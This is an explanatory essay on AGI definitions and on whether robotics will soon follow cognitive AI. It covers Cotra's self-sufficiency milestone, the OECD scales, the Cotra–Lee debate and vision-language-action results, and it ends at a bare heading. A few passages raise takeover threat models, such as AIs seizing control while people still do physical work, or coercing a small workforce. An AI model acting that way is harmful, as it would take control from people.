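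The milestone also depends on deployment, since AIs capable of running the power plants might still fail if people had been doing the repairs. Cotra considers this an advantage. In Planned Obsolescence, she writes that she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their work as soon as AI can do it, with regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks adding at most a couple of years. The milestone brings out her real disagreement about the future with anyone who expects a much longer delay.

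But forecasters can agree on a date for self-sufficiency and disagree about what will delay it. One might say 2050 because good controllers are hard to make, and another because factories are slow to build. Distinguishing these views would require asking for two dates: when AI could run its own supply chain if it had enough robots, and when it will have enough.

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. By this forecast, if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, the AIs could probably go on growing and changing for centuries. The forecast covers robots as well as software, and it doesn't follow from the definition. Lee's median for the same milestone is 50 years, partly because he doubts that robot bodies are nearly good enough.

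AIs would have to be self-sufficient to outlive humanity, but Cotra warns against treating self-sufficiency as the start of takeover risk, because AIs might take control while people still did essential physical work for them.

### Buterin's version grants the robots

Vitalik Buterin defines AGI as AI that could keep civilization going without people if it had a robot body. His definition doesn't require the robots to be deployed, whereas Cotra's requires that AIs already have the robots they need. If an engineer finished a superb robot controller tomorrow, an AI that used it might meet Buterin's definition the same day, but it would not meet Cotra's until robots were working in the mines and power plants.

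Buterin's definition therefore comes closer to a test of ability alone, but it doesn't specify how capable the bodies are or how many the AI gets. If the AI gets millions of bodies as capable as a person's, its success depends only on its knowledge and its controller. If it gets today's robots, it may fail because of their hands. Cotra's AIs also only have to sustain and multiply themselves, while "civilization" in Buterin's definition could include much more.

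According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik*, Buterin admits that the definition is very hard to measure. But he says it captures what many people feel is the difference between AGI and the AI they are used to, a tool that constantly depends on human input.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Later in 2026, Cotra set out a series of milestones for any sector of the economy, based on how much output would fall if people stopped working in it. In every major sector, the fall would always have been 100%. If nobody did any farm work, for example, combine harvesters would sit idle.

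- **Adequacy** is the first point at which machines could produce anything at all without people.
- **Parity** is the first point at which removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people.
- **Supremacy** is the first point at which removing the people would increase output.

Suppose a farm grows 100 tonnes of grain a year, and people could grow 95 tonnes without AI, using ordinary tractors. As the AI and its robots improve, the farm might go through these stages (the numbers are invented):

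| Stage | People and AI together | AI alone | People alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before adequacy | 100 tonnes | 0 | 95 |
| Adequacy | 105 tonnes | 2 | 95 |
| Parity | 150 tonnes | 100 | 95 |
| Supremacy | 200 tonnes | 205 | 95 |

At adequacy, the farm would still lose 98% of its harvest without people. At parity, removing the people would reduce the harvest by 50 tonnes, and removing the AI would reduce it by 55. People are still very useful then because they do some jobs much better than the robots. At supremacy, the farm would harvest 5 tonnes more without people. Cotra compares this to chess, where the best a human partner can do is defer to the computer on every move.

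The table also shows that AI reaches parity when it can produce more alone than people can alone, so the date depends on which equipment people are allowed to keep. Cotra thinks yields would probably fall by well over 90% if farmers had to give up all their machinery. If "people alone" meant people with hand tools, AI would reach parity on this farm at less than 10 tonnes, perhaps soon after adequacy. Her definition removes only the AI, so the farmers presumably keep their tractors, but a forecasting question would have to specify this.

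Cotra applies the three thresholds to two sectors that she expects to set the pace for the rest, which gives six milestones.

| | AI research | AI production |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adequacy | AI could make some progress toward better AI without any researchers | AI could produce some chips and power without any workers |
| Parity | Losing the AI would slow research more than losing the researchers | Losing the AI would cut production more than losing the workers |
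| Supremacy | Research would go faster without the researchers | Production would rise without the workers |

AI research is mostly remote work, while AI production includes factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems. Cotra expected AI to become adequate at research within a couple of years, reach parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and reach supremacy within another year. She expected production to then depend mainly on installing AI in enough places and building enough actuators, because AI that advanced could learn physical skills from far less data.

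That last step is the assumption that robotics follows. Because research and production have separate milestones, a skeptic can accept all of Cotra's dates for research and still reject her view of production. Separating them is a big improvement on a definition like Amodei's, in which a prediction about designing robots is easy to miss. It also measures the lag better than subtracting one Metaculus median from the other, since the same thresholds apply to both sectors. The lag still wouldn't depend only on robotics, because building a chip factory takes years even with good robots.

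Adequacy in production is also a weaker standard than self-sufficiency. If AIs could make only one new chip for every three that wore out, they would be adequate, but their population would shrink.

### How anyone would know

In 2026, Cotra thought that research at an AI company would probably stop within weeks if its agents had to continue without human researchers, but she wasn't sure. Tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might advance the field slightly over several years. She expects AI to reach the milestone of barely managing research on its own without anyone being able to tell, because no company would hand research over to AI that was barely adequate.

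Self-sufficiency is even harder to test, because a decisive test would require removing all the people, including anyone who could record the result. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work, people still do a few tasks, and nobody knows how hard those people would be to replace. Experiments could reduce the uncertainty. For example, a company might run a chip factory for a month with nobody inside. But the factory would still get spare parts and chemicals from suppliers that employed people, so the experiment would test only one part of the supply chain.

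In her conversation with Lee, Cotra suggests a more practical measure, the number of people needed to keep the current AI population running. She guesses tens of millions. Researchers could estimate the number by listing what people and machines do at each stage of production, then track whether it falls. The difference between needing a million people and needing a thousand would matter a great deal, because an AI trying to take over might be able to persuade or coerce a thousand.

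She also proposes asking how skilled those people must be. AI might be able to sustain itself with the help of unskilled workers who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, as in philh's coffee experiment but on the scale of an industry. Lee agrees that this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, although he thinks it would take far more than a thousand workers. The time between the two milestones would measure fairly directly how far robotics lags behind cognitive ability.

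### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization that advises on economic and social policy, tracks AI with ratings instead of future events. Its AI Capability Indicators rate AI from 1 to 5 on nine scales, where 1 means a problem that AI has already solved and 5 means matching all aspects of the human ability. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, list these ratings:

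| Scale | Rating |
| --- | --- |
| Language | 3 |
| Creativity | 3 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 |
| Vision | 3 |
| Social interaction | 2 |
| Problem solving | 2 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 |
| Manipulation | 2 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 |

In manipulation, or handling objects, a level 2 robot can pick up toy blocks and put them in a box. Setting a table is level 3, unloading a dishwasher is level 4, and helping a person get dressed is level 5. Robotic intelligence is the ability to combine movement, perception and judgment to pursue a goal. Level 2 of robotic intelligence includes fruit-picking robots, and level 4 includes a robot cook that chooses ingredients based on what is available.

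According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, experts settled the ratings in November 2024, long before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Even that achievement might not raise the problem-solving score as much as one would expect, because the scale mainly measures how much of a messy situation a system has to interpret for itself, and mathematicians had already stated the problem precisely. Level 5 requires a system to notice and solve problems that nobody has defined, including social ones.

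The scales don't fully separate mind and body. The OECD gave ChatGPT-4o a 2 for social interaction partly because it has no body. Level 5 of the robotic intelligence scale requires common sense and ethical judgment, so a robot with perfect control of its hands could still score badly. The manipulation scale measures the controller and the hand together, so a low score could be due to either. Elena Messina, who wrote that scale, found 11 suitable benchmark tasks, but none tested levels 4 or 5 comprehensively.

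Still, separate ratings allow Hobbs and colleagues to describe futures that the Forecasting Research Institute's three scenarios can't. These are some of their possibilities for 2030:

| Scenario | Language | Problem solving | Manipulation | Robotic intelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress Continues | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Digital-Only AI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Progress Accelerates | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
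| AGI | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the "Digital-Only AI" scenario, AI gets much better at thinking while robots hardly improve. In "Progress Accelerates", AI matches people on all seven of the other scales but not on the two robotic ones. Hobbs and colleagues don't present these scenarios as forecasts and assign them no probabilities. The levels also can't be used to measure a lag in years, since moving from level 4 to 5 may be much harder in manipulation than in language.

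Nine separate ratings can't be used to date the arrival of AGI without deciding which ones count. The OECD suggests level 5 on every scale as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence, which would require AI to be able to dress a person. Yet the same chapter says that AGI usually means matching human "cognitive and social abilities", a definition that leaves out this physical skill. Each rating also describes the best AI of any kind, so nine different machines could each reach level 5 on one scale without any of them being general.

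For many decisions, separate dates for cognitive and physical milestones would be more useful than a single date for AGI. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, which applies the indicators to occupations, finds that some occupations are most exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robotics and machine vision. An accountant and a roofer would therefore need to follow different scales. A law that takes effect when AGI arrives would still need a single threshold, and legislators would have to decide whether it includes physical skill.

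### "Physical AGI" as a separate goal

Some roboticists have given physical ability a goal of its own. *Physical AI*, a book-length review from Shanghai AI Laboratory, calls the field's ultimate goal "Physical AGI". It describes this kind of generality along four dimensions:

- **Breadth** is the range of physical conditions a system can handle. Counting tasks is a poor measure of it, because many tasks use the same grip, while a slight change in friction can require a different one.
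- **Depth** is how well the system performs within that range, including how reliably it recovers from mistakes.
- **Plasticity** is how cheaply it learns when its existing skills aren't enough. Demonstrations and other human help count as costs.
- **Continuity** is whether it keeps what it has learned.

Suppose a robot that clears tables has to pick up a very thin wineglass for the first time. If its usual grip works, it has shown breadth. If it has to learn a gentler grip, the number of glasses it breaks while learning is one measure of its plasticity. If it has forgotten the new grip by the next dinner, it lacks continuity.

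Physical AGI requires broad understanding and reasoning as well as physical skill, so a dexterous robot with poor judgment would not qualify. A system that did qualify might already be an AGI under many cognitive definitions. In that case, Physical AGI would be a stricter version of AGI rather than its physical counterpart.

*Physical AI* treats generality as relative to a stated range of tasks, a standard of performance and a limit on learning, but it doesn't specify these for Physical AGI. A forecaster would have to choose them before giving a date, for instance by asking when a robot will be able to clear tables in 95% of homes after an hour of practice in each.

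## The argument over whether cognitively general AI would soon master robotics

In a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra thought self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee put the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, with a median of about fifty years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. They disagree because Lee doubts that AI will have good enough bodies, or enough of them, not because Cotra expects it to be much more intelligent. Cotra recalled a tweet in which Lee said it wouldn't surprise him if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years.

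Cotra and Lee both have some credibility on this question. Cotra recently came third out of 413 people who forecast AI developments, according to Wiblin's *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan* (2026). Lee has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots, which have spread more slowly than he expected.

Cotra's argument, most of which she sets out in Planned Obsolescence, goes like this:

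1. AI takes over AI research, which then has the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands.
2. The resulting AI can learn new skills from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need.
3. Those skills include operating robots, as well as mining, electrical engineering and chipmaking.
4. Existing robot bodies are good enough, or AI can design better ones.
5. What remains is to install AI in enough places and build enough actuators.

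Her newsletter only implies the step about bodies, but she defended it in the debate, where Lee attacked it harder than any other.

An argument like this can fail even if every step looks likely. If each step had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all of them are true would be only 33%. For a 50% chance, each step would need to be about 87% likely. But Cotra's forecast doesn't rest on this argument alone. Companies are already building robots without waiting for AI to take over AI research, and she thinks superintelligent AI might build tiny, partly biological machines instead of robots.

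### Learning a skill from less data

Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, so it is no longer far-fetched that AI will take over AI research. But this would help robotics only if the research makes AI better at more than AI research. An AI researcher can quickly test whether a change makes a model better at programming, while testing whether it makes a robot better at folding shirts takes an afternoon with a physical robot. Cotra worries, in Wiblin's summary, that AI might be good at AI research and bad at everything else, including safety research, and the same imbalance would leave robots clumsy.

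People learn physical skills from little data, which is the best reason to think that a machine could too. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, defends this part of the argument in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5*. He points out that a person learning to operate a machine is passable within a few hours and proficient within months, and that even the hardest machines take at most several thousand hours to master. But that person has already spent twenty years or more learning how objects behave, and an AI would need to get that background too, perhaps from video.

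Physical practice is also slow. A robot can't pick up a million glasses in the afternoon a model needs to read a million pages. A researcher quoted in *Teaching robots*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, says that collecting one minute of data takes one minute of real time. Each attempt also changes the starting conditions for the next.

Binder's answer is to use many robots at once. Most of the movements a hand has to learn take only a second or two, so a fleet of arms, or a simulator, could make vast numbers of attempts, and developers could copy the results to every robot. If a skill took 10,000 hours of practice, a thousand arms could complete it in ten hours. The limit would then matter mainly for skills with slow feedback, such as repairing a pump so that it still works a month later.

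How much of the work of mastering robotics an AGI could already do depends on how AGI is defined. METR's definition requires an AI to handle complex projects that take months as well as an expert would, and it is hard to imagine an AI doing that without learning on the job. An AI could meet the weak Metaculus question's criteria even if the only new skill it learned was playing an old video game.

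### From remote work to robot arms

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job would have the skills it needs to operate machinery. Those jobs include mechanical engineering and animation, and doing them all takes real-time control, spatial reasoning, continual learning and an ability to predict how things move. His argument doesn't depend on AI taking over AI research or on runaway self-improvement.

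Real-time control is the doubtful item on that list. A mechanical engineer can spend a week deciding how a gripper should close, and an animator can redraw a falling glass until it looks right, so neither job requires quick reactions. The remote jobs that do are mostly ones like flying a drone or driving a robot, which a definition of AGI might or might not count. Binder thinks leaving them out would be gerrymandering. He accepts that an AI could in principle do paperwork and programming without being able to run machines, but he doesn't expect AI to develop that way. If he is right, an AI that has expert knowledge but crushes glasses when it handles them will never exist, or won't exist for long.

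Large models also react too slowly to control fingers directly. Binder expects faster controllers to handle the quick movements, as they already do at several companies. He points out that general models can run a robot arm or fly a drone by watching the scene and choosing the next action. OpenAI relied on a similar idea in November 2026, when it closed its robotics team for the second time and decided to control robots with general-purpose models.

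Even an AGI with no talent for movement could work as robotics engineers do, by collecting demonstrations, training a controller, testing it and trying again. This argument is safer than Binder's because it doesn't assume that animation and catching a glass draw on the same skill. But it implies that the AGI would take longer to master robotics, since it would have to carry out a robotics project instead of controlling a robot directly.

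### Whether the bodies are good enough

In the debate, Cotra asked whether today's humanoid robots aren't very useful because of bad bodies or bad brains. She leans toward brains, which she thinks were also the main obstacle for self-driving cars. If she is right about humanoids, the robots that factories already make could become useful as soon as someone has a good enough controller.

Lee thinks robots' bodies are bad too. The human hand has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, whereas dancing is easier for robots than picking something up without crushing it. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2025) is even more pessimistic about robots' hands.

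Binder replies that most work doesn't need such a good hand. People with anesthetized fingertips grip too hard and fumble quick movements, but they can still hold a brimming glass without spilling it. Amputees farm, weld and work in construction with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers on a cable with almost no sense of touch. Anyone can test how much a bad hand can do by clearing a table in mittens. A robot welder doesn't have to grip a torch if an engineer bolts the torch to its arm.

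Binder also estimates how much work needs hands. He imagines an economy devoted to producing more machines, and sorts its tasks by what it would take to automate them. More than half are unnecessary or could be done remotely. Another 6% involve operating vehicles and other machines, 8% involve looking at or measuring things, and the remaining third need movement and dexterity. He guesses that today's robots couldn't do a few percent of all the tasks, especially threading floppy cables and working by feel on things nobody can see, such as a connector behind a panel.

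That economy has no waiters, doctors or care-home aides, because robots can make more robots without them. So even if Binder's estimate is right, a health ministry can learn almost nothing from it about when a robot could help someone get dressed.

The hooks and mittens show that a clever controller can make up for a bad hand, but the rest of the body matters too. A farmer with a hook still has legs and a back that work all day, heal after minor injuries and last for decades. In his other complaint, Lee contrasts the human body with a prototype that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repairs after a few days.

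The rarity of teleoperated robots gives Lee some support. If existing robot bodies were good enough for most physical work, companies could hire people in low-wage countries to operate them, without waiting for better AI. Binder says such robots are rare because remote control has been worthwhile only where people couldn't be present, such as around radioactive material. He also thinks that teleoperation is clumsy, so a robot's body may be capable of more than its operator can make it do. That is plausible for delicate work, but clumsy control doesn't explain short battery life or motors that wear out.

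Cost could decide the matter. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Lee says a robot that had to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor wouldn't be economically viable. On Binder's numbers it might be, because it would do about $5,000 worth of work before it broke down and would make money if the repair was quick and cost less than that. But a robot that worked at half a person's speed and spent half its time charging would do only about $1,260 worth of work a week, and shipping it to a factory and back could use up most of that.

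If today's robot bodies aren't good enough, AI might design better ones. Binder considers this an engineering problem that doesn't require new science, because AI operators could report exactly what was going wrong and improve the next version. Lee is less confident. Airplanes are in some ways more sophisticated than birds, but nobody is close to building a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. Similarly, a robot hand that heals after a cut might need a different kind of technology from steel and plastic, and that technology could take decades to develop.

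Lee thinks it would take ten to twenty years to go from a prototype with all the characteristics of a human body to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Since his median for self-sufficient AI is fifty years, he seems to expect the prototype to take about thirty or forty. Most of his delay would then come from invention, the part that millions of AI engineers would be most likely to shorten. Cotra and Lee disagree about how quickly AI far more intelligent than people could discover radically new technology, which may explain more of the gap between their forecasts than anything about today's robots.

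### Building the robots and putting them to work

Lee's doubts about deployment come from experience. Six years before the debate, he went to George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch along sidewalks at four miles an hour. He wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, although he doesn't think they needed a major breakthrough. He suspects that reliability, maintenance and thin profits held them back. Similarly, Waymo's driving software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and it was very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99% would take.

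Binder argues that Waymo has expanded slowly because its AI isn't very smart. The company has to map each new city and build custom software for it, which would be unnecessary if the car had human-level intelligence. This is a good explanation for Waymo, but sidewalk robots also have problems that smarter AI would not fix, such as broken wheels and low margins.

Lee therefore expects people and specialized machines to keep depending on each other. For most tasks, a simple robot bolted to a factory floor is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid and can do 90% of the work, as long as a person brings it the parts. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn the remaining tasks, including mining, construction and repair. She thinks they will learn them at around the same time through very broad training, as AI did with essay writing and programming.

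She also thinks automation would be very profitable in chipmaking, where her forecast most depends on those profits, because chip factories can't keep up with the demand for AI chips and companies would gain a lot from automation that increased production. In Planned Obsolescence, she adds that AI companies could take over parts of the supply chain that were slow to automate.

Lee isn't sure that physical labor limits chip production. The limit may instead be know-how that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but their machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies would train AI on this know-how because doing so is profitable, and that a good enough learner could recover the rest by trial and error. Lee's objection is serious for AI that has to survive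 without people, but it hardly matters for a robot that clears tables.

A shortage of parts or power could also slow progress. In the comments on *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, a post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, a reader expected scarce resources to hold AGI back. Byrnes answered that AGIs would find ways around any scarce component, since brains show that human-level computing is possible with sugar, water and oxygen. The reader replied that progress is limited by the slowest input, and that a major redesign probably involves many steps that must be done in sequence. The example of the brain doesn't answer this objection, because it shows that such a design exists but not that anyone could find a similar one and manufacture it within a few years.

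Byrnes thinks economists go wrong by treating AGI as a tool and not as something more like a new intelligent species. He suggests that they take their explanation of how an economy absorbs a growing human population, replace "humans" with "AGIs", and accept the result. Binder similarly compares AGI to arriving skilled laborers, who find work much faster than a new kind of machine spreads. The comparison works well for office jobs, but an AGI couldn't start work as a roofer until somebody built it a body, which an immigrant already has.

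Even people who accept the whole argument expect some delay:

- In an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in October 2025, Cotra expected AI to surpass every human expert at remote tasks in the early 2030s. She thought it might then take a year or two to build and control enough robots to run its own supply chain, though she was very unsure how hard this would be.
- *The Autofac Era* also expects AI to automate almost all physical labor one or two years after mental labor. It attributes the delay to the time needed to manufacture robots and to organized resistance by workers.
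- Binder expects the build-out to take several years, but thinks that working out what to build would add little to that, because engineers could do it along the way.

Someone who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. The same is true of much of his case for robots. He shows that plausible machines could do many tasks, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks robots could never do them, but Lee mostly doubts that the machines will be cheap and durable soon.

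Cotra and Lee would both change their minds if robotics developed differently than they expect over the next two or three years. Cotra would push back her dates for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated. She would also like to know whether $100 million could buy a great robot hand, because that would show whether good hands are beyond today's engineers or just unprofitable. Lee would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids as a sign that he was wrong, even if their hands were poor, since people could redesign machines to have bigger knobs. If specialized robots spread but humanoids didn't, Cotra would conclude that more of the AI supply chain was running without people, while Lee would take it as evidence that people were still essential for the last few percent of the work.

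### AI that directs human hands

Before good robots exist, AI could get physical work done by telling people what to do. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note, predicts that this will be the first stage of AI's effect on physical production, because it requires progress only in cognitive ability. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would watch their work, advise them in real time and coordinate large projects.

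Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Advice would make the average worker about twice as productive, better management would make organizations about three times as productive, and people leaving office jobs would double the number of manual workers. Multiplying these gives 12, which Forethought rounds down. Ten is probably still too high. The best firms are ahead partly because they have better workers and equipment, so multiplying the gains from advice and management counts some of the same advantage twice. Doubling the number of manual workers also wouldn't double output unless the supply of materials, such as bricks, doubled too.

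Lee also expects this to be possible well before robots can replace people, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He and Cotra disagree about how many workers AI would need to sustain itself this way. Cotra thinks thousands might be enough alongside millions of robots, because the people would do only the odd jobs. Lee thinks those jobs are too scattered for so few people to cover. If AI needs something from a mine in Chile, a person has to be at that mine to do the 1% of the work that the robots can't.

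This is also a problem for Binder, who relies on human workers to fill the gaps that robots leave. He calculates that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. But if robots took over 99% of the work at a small mine with four employees, less than 20 minutes of human work a day would remain, and somebody would still have to be there to do it. The mine would go from four workers to one, saving 75% of its labor rather than 99%. Large sites would come closer to Binder's figure because they could keep one person busy with many small jobs.

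Directing people wouldn't help an AI pass the coffee test, since nobody may physically help the robot, but it matters a great deal for predicting how AI will affect jobs. A care home might be able to train aides in weeks if an AI told them through an earpiece how to lift each resident safely, though it would still need about as many aides. An electrician might lose the advantage of years of training even if robots couldn't do the wiring. A forecast of when robots will be able to do these jobs would miss both effects.

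### Strong, moderate and weak forms of the assumption

People who say that robotics will follow cognitive AGI may be making claims of very different strength.

| Form | What it claims | Who holds something like it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | General AI can control robots well without a separate robotics effort | OpenAI, when it closed its revived robotics team in November 2026; Binder, about control but not about building robots |
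| Moderate | AI speeds up a robotics effort that still takes years | Cotra; Second Thoughts |
| Weak | Robotics follows eventually | Lee |

Lee gives a 10–20% chance that self-sufficient AI never arrives, and he thinks smart enough AI would probably "figure something out". He therefore accepts something close to the weak form, which would be true even if the robots took two centuries. He rejects the assumption that robotics follows because it includes the word "soon".

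The strong form covers only the controller. If it were true, an AGI could clear a table on the day somebody connected it to a good robot arm, but most homes would still not have one. Even people who hold the strong form therefore need to estimate how fast factories can build robots.

A definition that leaves out physical skill doesn't depend on any of the three forms. They matter when someone uses a definition to draw a conclusion about physical work.

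| Definition | Conclusion someone might draw | Form needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's | Once AI can do non-physical work, general-purpose robots will arrive within a few years | Moderate |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | It will operate existing robots from the start | Strong |
| Buterin's | An AI that can do all desk work qualifies as soon as it has a body | Strong |
| OpenAI's, if "most work" includes plumbing | An AI that can do all desk work will soon qualify | Moderate |
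| Cotra's self-sufficient AI | AI that surpasses experts at remote work will become self-sufficient within a few years | Moderate |

The definition of AGI on the blog Second Thoughts also depends heavily on the moderate form, as the reader who questioned its forecast about robots pointed out. In support of the forecast, the author argued that AI could help roboticists, that the training methods behind language models also seem to work for robots, and that investors would pour in money once capable robots looked close. The author was less sure about progress on robot hardware, where Lee expects the longest delays.

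## Evidence on whether better general models make better robots

OpenAI said it closed its robotics team in November 2026 because general-purpose models could already control robots directly. If so, better general models should also make better robots. Researchers have tested this by retraining general models to output movements, using them to direct robots that already have controllers, and using them to write robots' software. So far, better general models seem to make robots much better at planning and much easier to program, but their effect on movement is less consistent.

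### Building a vision-language-action model

Developers usually turn a general model into a robot controller by building a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes images and an instruction and outputs movements. They start with a vision-language model trained on huge numbers of images and texts from the web. Its vision encoder turns an image into numbers, which a language model uses to answer questions about the image. At this stage the model can identify a wineglass and describe it as fragile, but it has not yet been trained to output the movements for picking one up.

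Next, the model learns from demonstrations. People teleoperate a robot while a computer records the camera images, the instruction and the arm's movements. Training then adjusts the model until it predicts the operator's movements from the images and the instruction. In *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), training reduces roughly this error:

*error = (distance between the predicted and demonstrated hand positions)² + a penalty for wrongly opening or closing the gripper*

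Developers also have to choose how the model will output movements. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) describes two common methods. OpenVLA, which is built on the language model Llama 2, divides each part of a movement into small steps and outputs them one after another, as a chatbot outputs words. π0, developed by Physical Intelligence, has a separate network called an action expert that produces continuous movements. The company trained its successor, π0.5, on a mix of robot demonstrations and images and text unrelated to robots.

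Some developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model practices and training reinforces whatever led to success. It can be hard to tell how much this helps. ThinkAct, a controller with this extra training, succeeded at 70.9% of long tasks in the Libero simulator, while Zhang and colleagues got 45.0% from the same starting model without it. But they suspect the difference arises because ThinkAct also receives readings of the robot arm's position. In another simulator, SimplerEnv, ThinkAct did slightly worse than their version.

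A stronger general model directly improves only the starting point for the robot's training. It might also reduce the number of demonstrations the robot needs, since the robot wouldn't have to learn from them what a wineglass is, and the model could judge whether a practice attempt had succeeded. But web pages contain very little about exactly how hard to squeeze a glass, so the robot still has to learn that from demonstrations or practice.

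### Pretrained and untrained starting models

Zhang and colleagues turned nine vision-language models into robot controllers, using the same method and robot data for each. For three of the models, they also trained a version that started from random weights, with no knowledge from the web.

| Starting model | Calvin, pretrained | Calvin, untrained | SimplerEnv, pretrained | SimplerEnv, untrained |
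| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5VL-3B | 3.9 | 1.4 | 48.0% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 4.1 | 1.8 | 46.8% | 18.2% |
| PaliGemma-1 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 55.3% | 14.5% |

In the Calvin simulator, the robot attempts five tasks in a row, and the score is the average number it completes over 1,000 attempts. The test scene has different colors from the training scenes. The SimplerEnv score is the success rate over 96 attempts at four tasks, such as picking up a carrot or stacking a cube.

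Pretraining more than doubled every score, so knowledge from the web helps a robot move. But this only shows that some pretraining is better than none. For robotics to follow from general ability, better general models would also have to make better controllers.

Zhang and colleagues found that models with greater general ability tended to control robots better in one simulator but not in two others. They measured general ability mostly by scores on questions about images. Its correlation with success at controlling a robot, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, was 0.84 on Calvin, −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on Libero. KosMos-2, the smallest of the nine models, scored highest on SimplerEnv and second highest on Libero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that general ability is a poor predictor of how well a model controls a robot.

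That conclusion may be too strong. With only 96 attempts per model, a SimplerEnv score can easily be off by four or five percentage points, and the nine scores range only from 45% to 60%, so much of that spread could be luck. General ability did matter in Calvin, where each model made ten times as many attempts. The Libero result is harder to dismiss, because each model made 500 attempts.

The Calvin result also has a weakness, because the correlation may reflect how Alibaba trains its Qwen models rather than general ability. Six of the nine models belong to the Qwen family, and they beat the other three. Within the family, though, larger models did not do better. The best overall score went to a Qwen model with about 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), slightly ahead of one with about 31 billion.

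*GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) reports a similar comparison on real robots, in which a larger starting model again did not consistently make a better robot. A controller that started from Gemma 4 did well on more structured tasks, but only the one that started from PaliGemma2 ever folded a shirt.

None of this shows what would happen with a much stronger starting model. These experiments used models small enough for outside researchers to retrain, and today's best general models are far more capable.

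The tests may also be too easy, in that a robot can often succeed without the instructions. *LangForce* (2026) trained a controller without showing it the instructions, and it still succeeded 44.6% of the time across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a controller that was given them. The test scenes looked so much like the training scenes that the robot could usually guess the task from the picture. A starting model that understands language better would therefore have almost no advantage on such a test.

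### Seeing well enough to act

Zhang and colleagues found a bigger problem in vision. When they kept the vision encoder fixed while training the rest of the controller, PaliGemma-1's score on Calvin fell from 3.5 tasks to 0.5, and Qwen2.5VL-7B's fell from 4.1 to 2.8. The encoder evidently doesn't extract the information a controller needs. A model can identify a glass in a picture without computing exactly how far the rim is from the gripper.

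One explanation is that the encoder had learned from photographs and handled the simulator's artificial images poorly. To check, the researchers first trained a Qwen model to predict a robot's movements from real photographs, then turned it into a controller with a fixed encoder. Success on SimplerEnv rose from 27.6% to 45.7% if the encoder had been trained during that first stage, but only to 28.0% if just the language model had been. So the encoder seems to lack information about movement, not just exposure to simulated images.

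Training a model to answer questions about robots didn't make it better at controlling them. Seven kinds of extra training, including pointing at objects, estimating distances and predicting which way an arm would move next, each made the resulting controller slightly worse on the Calvin robot benchmark. This included one that had improved the model's score on a test of the skill being trained by 60%.

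Vision is also a weak point of the best general models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. But their average fell to 85.8% when a question counted only if they answered every version of it correctly on every try.

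Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped far less with these questions than with text. This matters for forecasts about robots, because a model that gets better at mathematics by reasoning for longer may not get much better at seeing. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can answer, also found consistent weaknesses.

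Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong, so their results don't measure how often vision fails in everyday use. Still, even rare mistakes add up. If clearing a table took 20 visual judgments and a robot had a 97% chance of getting each one right, it would get all 20 right only 54% of the time. A robot that could look again before acting would do better.

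Current controllers fail much more under unfamiliar viewpoints. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compares controllers on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the conditions of each LIBERO task.

| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lighting | 85.0% | 88.7% |
| Camera | 13.8% | 56.4% |
| Robot's starting position | 6.0% | 31.9% |

These controllers had apparently learned movements that worked only from one viewpoint and one starting position, whereas a person who can clear a table from one side can also clear it from the other. This limitation would be a serious problem in an unfamiliar kitchen.

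### General models in charge of robots

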